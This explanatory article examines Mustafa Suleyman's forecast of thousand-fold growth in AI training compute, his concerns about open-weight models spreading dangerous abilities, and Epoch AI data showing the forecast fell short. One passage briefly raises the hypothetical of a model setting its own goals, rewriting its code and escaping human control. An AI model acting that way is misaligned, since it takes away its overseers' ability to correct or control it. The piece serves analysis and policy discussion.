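# Thousand-fold growth in AI training compute and the spread of dangerous capabilities

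## The 1,000-fold forecast and what it means

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Developers of the most capable models of the day, known as frontier models, have multiplied that total many times over since 2010, and many people in the field treat its growth as the main driver of progress in AI. Some of them also worry about who will end up with the resulting abilities. In September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman predicted that models would soon be 1,000 times larger and that, if companies kept giving such models away, individuals would gain powers that only organisations and states have had.

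Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and in 2022 he left Google to start Inflection AI, a chatbot company. He made the forecast while promoting his book *The Coming Wave*, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit whose podcast often covers risks from AI. He said AI companies would be training models "1,000x larger" than those of the time within three years, that is, by September 2026. He said Inflection itself would reach 100 times the size of the frontier models of the time within 18 months. He expected open-source models to stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. He also thought that people who talked of a single training run costing $10 billion had miscalculated, and that such a run was at least five years away.

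### Dangerous models and the spread of power

Suleyman gave the thousand-fold figure when Wiblin asked whether companies should keep open-sourcing their most advanced models. He replied that he was worried about later generations, "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude" beyond those of 2023, meaning models 100 to 10,000 times larger. He compared their effect to that of social media, which gave anyone the reach of a newspaper without a newspaper's legal accountability. The later models would let people act as well as broadcast, by operating other software, persuading people and directing other AI systems.

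He distinguished this from the risk that a model might itself be dangerous, for example by setting its own goals or rewriting its own code, and escape human control. He placed that risk about a decade away, though he said that by ten years he meant only "medium term", and he saw misuse by people as the nearer problem. He therefore did not think it was dangerous to train a model 100 times larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and he saw no contradiction in warning about AI while building one of the world's largest supercomputers. He thought the main threat to the nation-state was the proliferation of power, but he also said that concentrated power risked authoritarianism, which he called equally bad.

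On this view, a model's size matters because it affects who can use it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch its customers and cut them off. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Suleyman and Wiblin, like many people, call such models "open source", though strictly the term also implies publishing the training code and data. Wiblin suggested that users could easily strip the safety training from published weights. Suleyman disagreed, saying that this took significant expertise, and Wiblin conceded that he had overstated the point.

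Suleyman accepted the open models of 2023. He said it was good that Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, was available, because he saw no material increase in catastrophic risk from it. But he objected to a policy of releasing every future generation regardless of its abilities. He acknowledged that preventing this would be "insanely hard" and that, as the head of a well-funded AI company, he had an obvious conflict of interest in proposing it.

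He gave a fuller account of the mechanism a month later, at The Economic Club of New York (2023). A valuable technology gets cheaper, he argued, because everybody wants it and engineers find more efficient ways of making it. This had already happened with image generation, where a good laptop could run a two-gigabyte file that produced new pictures. He expected the same to happen to models that carry out long sequences of actions. One of his examples was a person who wants to engineer a more transmissible strain of Covid. If only one person in 100 million wanted to do this, there would be about 80 such people worldwide. Most of them lack the money or the training today, but falling cost and difficulty would remove both obstacles. Nuclear weapons were easier to contain, he said, because they need scarce uranium and large plants that outsiders can observe.

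### The forecast of 2026

Microsoft made Suleyman chief executive of Microsoft AI in March 2024, according to TED's profile of him. He returned to the subject on 8 April 2026 in an MIT Technology Review article, *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026), and put the growth since 2010 at one trillion times. In a longer version published on his website the same day, *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026), he predicted "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028.

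The tone had changed a good deal. In the longer essay he expects the increase to turn chatbots into nearly human-level agents that write code for weeks or months, negotiate contracts and manage logistics. He discusses chips, memory, networks and energy at length but does not mention open release or misuse. The 2026 forecast therefore repeats the claim about growth without revisiting the 2023 warning.

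### Three meanings of "larger"

Suleyman did not say in the 80,000 Hours interview what would be 1,000 times larger. *AI training models will be "1,000x larger in three years"* (Future Timeline, 2023), published that same month, referred to "model training sizes", which could mean the number of parameters, training compute or effective compute. These can differ by factors of ten or more.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Suleyman pictures a room full of clerks with calculators, where every press of the equals key is one FLOP. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and a training run's total is the speed multiplied by the time. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Inflection was buying in 2023, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s. Inflection planned to have 22,000 of them by that December. At full speed they would perform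 about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. Real runs achieve less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

For a language model there is a simple way to estimate the total without knowing anything about the chips:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on any given token, N should count only those.

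Take GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

With 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, a developer could raise parameters and data by about 32 times each, to 5.5 trillion parameters and 9.5 trillion tokens. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's parameters would be far larger, at 175 trillion. Training it would take 1,000 times the compute on the same data, or a million times as much if the data also grew 1,000-fold.

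*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Algorithmic efficiency improves because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. If methods become ten times more efficient, a developer needs only 100 times the physical compute for a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

Compute is by far the most likely meaning of the 2023 forecast. At a meeting in the autumn of 2023, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, Suleyman said that models would soon be 100 times larger "in terms of compute", and he used the word in the same way at the Economic Club. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay he had written that August with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, also conflicts with the parameter reading. It put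 GPT-4 at over a trillion parameters and expected models of more than 100 trillion to be viable within five years, whereas a thousand-fold increase would have meant more than a quadrillion in three. The forecast probably extended a trend described in the same essay, which said that the compute behind the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years. Three more years at that pace would multiply compute by 1,000.

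| Source | Forecast growth | Period | What grows | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, September 2023 | 1,000 times | 3 years | "larger", no unit | 10 times |
| 80,000 Hours, on Inflection's own models | 100 times | 18 months | "larger", no unit | about 22 times |
| Council on Foreign Relations, autumn 2023 | 100 times | 12 to 18 months | compute | 22 to 100 times |
| The Economic Club of New York, October 2023 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 5 years | compute | 6 to 10 times |
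| Suleyman, April 2026 | 1,000 times | to the end of 2028 | "effective compute" | about 13 times |

If the forecast is about compute, it fits poorly with Suleyman's doubts about the $10 billion training run. He estimated that each new generation of chips gives two to three times more computation per dollar. Two generations in three years would give four to nine times more, so a run 1,000 times larger would still cost at least 110 times as much. If a frontier run cost $100 million in 2023, the larger run would cost $11 billion or more.

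The 2026 forecast is harder to interpret because Suleyman's essay uses "effective compute" in an unusual sense, to mean the calculations a computer actually performs during training rather than its theoretical peak. Two weeks later, in a post on X, Suleyman (2026) described the coming thousand-fold growth as being on top of the trillion-fold growth in training compute since 2010, which suggests that he meant physical operations. Yet the essay also includes better algorithms as a contributing factor, and cites research in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, better algorithms alone would contribute a factor of about 17 by the end of 2028. Physical compute would then have to grow about 60-fold under the usual definition of effective compute, which includes algorithmic gains, and the full 1,000-fold under Suleyman's.

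### From training compute to misuse

Training happens once, but every answer the model gives afterwards uses some inference compute. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, fewer than in training because the model no longer has to adjust its parameters. For GPT-3 that is 350 billion FLOP, so OpenAI could have generated some 900 billion tokens with the compute it used for training. Someone who obtains a finished model therefore needs only a small part of the hardware that its developer needed. Suleyman and Bremmer concluded that governments may be able to keep advanced chips away from those who want to train a frontier model, but can do little to stop the spread of one that already exists.

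Running costs also fall as developers learn to make smaller models. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that people were getting GPT-3-like abilities out of models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. He said these models were hugely cheaper to serve, though not to train. This fits the formulas, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs less than a hundredth of GPT-3's operations per token, but its developer may train it on many more tokens to make up for its small size.

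The whole argument, then, runs from compute to misuse in five steps:

1. Developers increase training compute about 1,000-fold in three years.
2. The larger models gain new abilities, some of them dangerous.
3. Each ability becomes cheaper to reproduce and to run after a frontier model first reaches it.
4. Open-weight models with the same ability appear two to three years behind the frontier.
5. Some of the many people who can now use it do serious harm.

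Any of these steps could fail even if the others held. Compute might grow on schedule but produce less ability than Suleyman expected, or developers might choose not to publish their strongest models. An attacker with a capable model might still lack materials or laboratory skill. If the first 1,000-fold models had arrived in September 2026, open-weight equivalents would have followed between September 2028 and September 2029, assuming a lag of two to three years.

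## How fast training compute has grown, and what became of the forecast

Suleyman's three years ended in September 2026. The leading model when he spoke was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, so the test of his forecast is whether anyone has since trained a model with 1,000 times as much compute. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, and most developers of later frontier models haven't published theirs either. Nearly all the figures come from outsiders, mainly Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute.

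### How outsiders estimate training compute

Training compute is simplest to estimate when a developer discloses how many parameters a model has (N) and how many tokens it learned from (D). Epoch then applies the formula C ≈ 6ND and multiplies the result by the number of passes the model made over the data. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the database's methods, Epoch prefers this approach because it doesn't require guessing how busy the chips were. Epoch used it to estimate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's large open-weight model of 2024. Since the model has 405 billion parameters, that figure implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

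Sometimes the developer describes the hardware instead. The estimate is then the number of chips, times the length of the run, times each chip's peak speed, times *utilisation*, the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. OpenAI said that it trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day). A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and Epoch assumed a utilisation of 30%:

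2,500 × 86,400 s × (1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of their hardware's peak speed. Few developers publish the exact figure. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what had driven the growth of training compute.

The calculation also depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but the arithmetic is less precise. Epoch counts every operation as one FLOP regardless of precision, so a developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits can double its FLOP total with the same chips.

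When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. It plots the benchmark scores of models with known training compute against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve (a benchmark is a standard set of test questions). It then uses the curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into an estimate of compute. Epoch repeats this for every benchmark it has and takes the median estimate.

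To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and predicted their totals from their scores. The predictions missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the prediction was 4.6 times too high. The method also tends to overestimate the compute of recent models, because developers keep learning to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch does not use it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on inference compute. Most frontier models since late 2024 are reasoning models, so this fallback is unavailable for many of the models that matter most here.

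Epoch labels its entries by confidence, and each label stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31. An estimate can still be "confident" if the utilisation had to be guessed. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP rests on second-hand reports of OpenAI's chips and training time. A factor of 31 either way gives a range from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, more than the largest public estimate for any model. The extremes are unlikely, but any figure expressed as a multiple of GPT-4's compute is rough.

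### Growth since 2020

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026. In September 2026, the summary of findings on Epoch AI's website gave a 90% interval of four to six times a year.

Suleyman's forecast required ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The gap between five and ten widens quickly when it compounds:

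| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Time to reach 1,000-fold | Date, counting from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.0 months | 64-fold | 5.0 years | September 2028 |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | 125-fold | 4.3 years | around the end of 2027 |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 216-fold | 3.9 years | July 2027 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1,000-fold | 3.0 years | September 2026 |

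The tenfold yearly growth that Suleyman and Bremmer had cited is close to what OpenAI reported in 2018, that the compute behind leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cites this finding in the background to *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and adds that researchers who looked at a broader set of models in 2022 found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. This much slower estimate was already in print when Suleyman made his forecast.

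Only language models came close to tenfold yearly growth in training compute. In an analysis of models released up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models had grown 9.5 times a year since June 2017. These models had started out much smaller than the largest systems in other areas of AI and were catching up. Among the ten largest language models, growth fell to about five times a year around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Suleyman's forecast required the faster growth to continue after language models had caught up.

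Epoch also found an earlier slowdown across frontier models of all kinds, with growth in training compute falling to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. It suggests, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, whereas runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. The result excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind game-playing systems that used enormous amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3. Training compute at individual companies grew much as it did across the field. Epoch's central estimates were five times a year for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and seven for Meta, though the intervals for OpenAI and Meta reached ten.

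Suleyman's more recent claim, that training compute has grown a trillion-fold since 2010, depends heavily on the starting point. Epoch AI measures growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, which compounds to about 20 billion-fold over 16 years. Its table of models begins with a small vision network from the University of Montreal, which took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in May 2010. The largest recent runs used a trillion times as much. But four months after the Montreal network, Johns Hopkins University published a language model that had used about 150 times as much compute as that network, and growth since then is closer to 10 billion-fold.

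### The record runs

The table below gives Epoch's estimates of training compute for the main record-holders since 2020. It leaves out two models that held the record between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The last column shows how much compute the largest run would have used at each date if compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Trend of 5 times a year (FLOP) |
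|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1/70 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| *Needed for the forecast* | | September 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 1,000 | 8 × 10²⁷ |

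Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), used about nine times as much training compute as Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI identifies it as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is one of the better ones because xAI and Musk said a good deal about the hardware and the training time. Grok 4 used less than a tenth more compute than Grok-3.

Epoch AI's summary still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, and none of the posts listed under its *Our latest work* between early November and 3 December concerns a larger one. At the trend of fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have grown roughly tenfold in seventeen months.

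Secrecy explains part of the gap. Epoch could say only that OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had each probably taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. But developers also seem to have held back from very large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies were putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. Grok 4 was a discouraging example, because xAI had given it more data than any other model but observers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. The forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives an outside estimate that the largest models of late 2025 used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, no more than Grok 4 used, and describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as especially small for its date.

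### What the undisclosed models could have used

OpenAI disclosed a little more about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, the last month of Suleyman's forecast. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model's training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip on which most AI models run) at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) adds that they were Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. OpenAI did not say how long the run took.

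That is enough for a rough estimate. Under the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one GB200, a chip of this generation, has the computing power of 2.53 H100s. With 16-bit arithmetic it would peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If OpenAI ran 100,000 of them for 100 days at 35% utilisation, the total would be:

100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

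This is 36 times GPT-4's training compute. The first and longest stage of training typically takes three to six months, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026). A run of that length would use 33 to 66 times GPT-4's compute, or up to about 130 times if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic throughout. Reaching 1,000 times on the same chips with 16-bit arithmetic would have taken more than seven years.

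Anthropic and Google have revealed less about their largest models, so the best check on them is the most compute their data centres could supply. The calculation below assumes that a company devoted a whole site to one training run for 100 days, again at 35% utilisation. Epoch defines an H100-equivalent by its 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but a developer may not be able to do all its training in 8 bits, so the main estimate uses the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

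| Hardware | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days, 16-bit | Relative to GPT-4 | The same with 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips (GPT-6 Astra) | 253,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 36 | 72 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 700,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 200 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 210 | 430 |
| *Needed for the forecast* | 7,000,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 1,000 | 2,000 |

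New Carlisle was the largest known site in Epoch's September summary, and Colossus 2 had replaced it by the November update. The German hardware site Hardwareluxx reports in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Colossus 2 contains 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. Counting each chip as 2.53 H100s, the total is equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, close to Epoch's figure of 1.5 million.

Nvidia has since published a measurement that supports the utilisation assumption. It trained a model with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300 chips and achieved 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian-language news report. If the arithmetic was 16-bit, that is about 42% of peak. At the same speed per chip, the 550,000 chips of Colossus 2 would perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 240 times the training compute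 of GPT-4. Tripling the number of chips from 4,096 to 12,288 reduced Nvidia's efficiency by less than 2%, but its cluster was still only about 2% of the size of Colossus 2, and delays in passing data between chips tend to grow with cluster size.

For a run that had to finish by September 2026, the ceiling was probably closer to 100 times GPT-4's compute than to 210 times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI used only about 615,000 H100-equivalents in all at the end of 2025, so much of Colossus 2 must be newer than that. A company could exceed the ceiling by training for longer or linking several sites, but not by enough to reach thousand-fold growth. OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, for research and customers together, and running all of them for 100 days would have produced about 250 times GPT-4's compute.

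The five developers in Epoch's estimates (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at that date. A 1,000-fold training run lasting 100 days would have needed seven million, or 3.5 million with 8-bit arithmetic, which is still slightly more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind used together.

No company comes close to using all its compute on one training run, either. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. The chips that trained Astra amount to about 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

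### The verdict in training compute

No model trained with a thousand times GPT-4's compute arrived by the forecast date. The largest run with a public estimate, Grok 4, used 24 times GPT-4's compute, and that ratio would have to be too low by a factor of about 40 for Grok 4 to have met the forecast. Astra probably used between 33 and 66 times GPT-4's compute, which would make the forecast 15 to 30 times too high. Even a company that had used the whole New Carlisle site for one run would have fallen short by a factor of five to ten.

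Suleyman's forecast is no more accurate if "larger" refers to the number of parameters. He and Bremmer put GPT-4 at over a trillion parameters. Industry estimates in the Financial Times report put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about eight trillion, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was training a model with as many as ten trillion in August 2026. Neither model is much more than ten times the size of GPT-4.

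He was much closer on the date than on the size. If the largest run used 40 times as much compute as GPT-4 in September 2026 and growth continues at five times a year, a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's will arrive in about September 2028, two years later than he forecast. The hardware is already close to sufficient. Colossus 2 could perform the 2.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP needed in under eight months with 8-bit arithmetic, or in about 15 months with 16-bit, if SpaceXAI used it for nothing else. Continued growth at that pace is less certain, because chips, power and money all limit it.

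Growth may already have slowed. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-3, it would reach about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026, well above any plausible figure for Astra. Compute grew roughly 3.4 to 3.8 times a year from GPT-3 to Astra with 16-bit arithmetic, slightly below Epoch's interval. This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because Epoch fits its trend to the five largest models at each date, and another developer may have trained a larger model than Astra without disclosing it.

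In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about a much lower threshold than Suleyman's: whether a developer from the US or elsewhere would train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP, 48 times GPT-4's training compute, before 1 June 2027. Astra would have reached this threshold if its training run lasted about 130 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or 65 days with 8-bit. But RAND Forecasting Initiative staff settle the question from developers' own statements or, failing those, from Epoch's estimates, so a company can pass 10²⁷ FLOP and leave the question open by not disclosing it. Even an estimate that Epoch labels speculative would count.

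### Inflection's own target

Suleyman set a bolder target for his own company, 100 times the frontier in 18 months, and told 80,000 Hours that Inflection would reach it "with the compute that we have". With GPT-4 as the frontier, the target was 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2025.

The 22,000 H100s that Inflection planned to install could not have trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 18 months. Running for six months at 35% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, they would have performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about six times GPT-4's training compute. Running for all 18 months would have brought the total to 17 times. Reaching 100 times would have required every chip to run continuously at its theoretical 8-bit peak from the day of the interview to the deadline. At the more realistic 16-bit speed, it would have taken nearly nine years.

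Inflection's models used less training compute than GPT-4. The company reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, which it announced in November 2023. It said that the next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch nevertheless lists 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2.5 because it assumes that the better model took at least as much compute as Inflection-2. On either figure, Inflection used about 200 times less compute than it had targeted.

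In March 2024, before the 18 months were up, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and what remained of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. When the deadline passed a year later, the largest publicly estimated training run by any developer was Grok-3's, which used 22 times as much compute as GPT-4's. By then, Suleyman's forecast to the Council on Foreign Relations that models would have 100 times the compute within 12 to 18 months was also failing.

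## What limits a 1,000-fold increase

Developers can put more compute into a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer, and the three effects multiply. Epoch AI measured how quickly each had grown among the largest models since 2018. The last column of the table below shows how much each would have to grow for a 1,000-fold increase if these rates continued.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth in three years | Growth by the time compute is up 1,000-fold |
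|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 4.8 times | 17 times |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 2.8 times | 6 times |
| *All three multiplied* | 3.6 times | 49 times | 1,000 times |

The combined growth rate of 3.6 times a year is lower than the 4.2 times a year that Epoch found by measuring training compute directly. Developers rarely disclose all three factors, so each factor's rate comes from a different set of models. For the models where Epoch knew all three factors, their product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

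If training compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes a little over five years, and the training run becomes ten times as long. Outside observers think OpenAI trained GPT-4 for about 100 days. A run ten times as long would take more than two and a half years, and no developer is likely to wait that long.

### The longest run worth starting

A developer largely commits to its chips and methods when it starts a run. Better ones appear while the run is under way, and a rival that starts later can use them. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and has to choose how long to train it. Training for L years means starting L years before that date, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the yearly rate of progress. The result is then proportional to:

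L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times more efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times more performance per dollar. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the best length would fall below six months.

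Training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach their length limit around May 2027, though Epoch's interval for the date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Compute growth would then slow from five times a year to about 3.6 times unless developers added chips faster. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies compute by only 2.6, so more and faster chips would have to supply the remaining factor of about 380 in a 1,000-fold increase.

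### Chips

A run with 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute needs seven million H100-equivalents if it lasts 100 days, or 2.7 million if it lasts 8.6 months. The world already has enough chips for either run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped another two million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

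The difficulty is getting enough AI chips into one training run. OpenAI trained Astra on at most about 2% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. The rest are spread across many companies, which use much of that capacity to answer customers' questions or run other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

The supply of AI chips is also growing more slowly than training compute has. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may recently have slowed a little further, but the change is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suggests it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

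Frontier developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. This difference in growth rates cannot last, because developers' combined share cannot exceed 100%. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. If four or five developers grow this quickly, they reach the limit sooner.

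Once that happens, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Maintaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling the world's yearly investment in AI chips and data centres, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Manufacturers can't produce more AI chips on demand. An AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, joins the parts in a step called advanced packaging. In August 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the main obstacles to faster production. TSMC was then more than doubling its packaging capacity in a year, from about 15,000 wafers a month to a planned 33,000 or more, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Making the processors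 was a smaller problem, since two million Nvidia H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* supports this diagnosis with a March 2026 finding that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

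### Power

The power needed for a 1,000-fold run depends on the chips and the length of training. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity for its 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a run on seven million H100-equivalents would need 11 GW. OpenAI uses more efficient Nvidia chips and, according to Epoch AI, had 1.9 GW for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the same run would need 7.6 GW. Either figure is several times the capacity of any existing data centre. But a developer that trained for 8.6 months instead of 100 days would need only about 3 to 4 GW.

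Chips also keep getting more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, whereas Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power capacity. The difference implies that computing per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but connecting it to the electricity grid can take longer. In 2024, Epoch AI reported that new American power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years to complete and transformers took up to two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants beside their data centres. Epoch estimated that by 2030 powering the chips would cost around 40% as much as the chips themselves,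 a large but not prohibitive expense.

A developer could also spread the run over several sites, each with its own power supply. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* reports that frontier developers have begun to do this and concludes that electricity is unlikely to hold back training before 2028. OpenAI expected its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts during 2027, which would be enough for a 1,000-fold run if the company used it for little else.

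### Training data

Larger models need more data. For a given amount of compute there is a best balance between parameters and tokens, and a common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model, is 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C ≈ 6ND gives:

C ≈ 120N²

If models train on about 20 tokens per parameter, parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute, or about 32-fold for a 1,000-fold increase. By this rule, a model with GPT-4's compute should have about 420 billion parameters and train on 8.4 trillion tokens. A model with 1,000 times as much compute should have 13 trillion parameters and train on 265 trillion tokens. The best ratio is uncertain, though. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the larger model would need about 370 trillion tokens.

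The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held around 500 trillion after removing duplicates, with a range from 100 trillion for collections that researchers had already compiled to 3,000 trillion if private text is included. Five hundred trillion is more than the 265 trillion a 1,000-fold run would need, but much of the web is spam or boilerplate. FineWeb, a large public training set, contains only about 15% of the tokens its compilers started with. A developer who had to be equally selective would keep 75 trillion of the 500 trillion tokens, and the model would have to train on them three or four times to reach 265 trillion.

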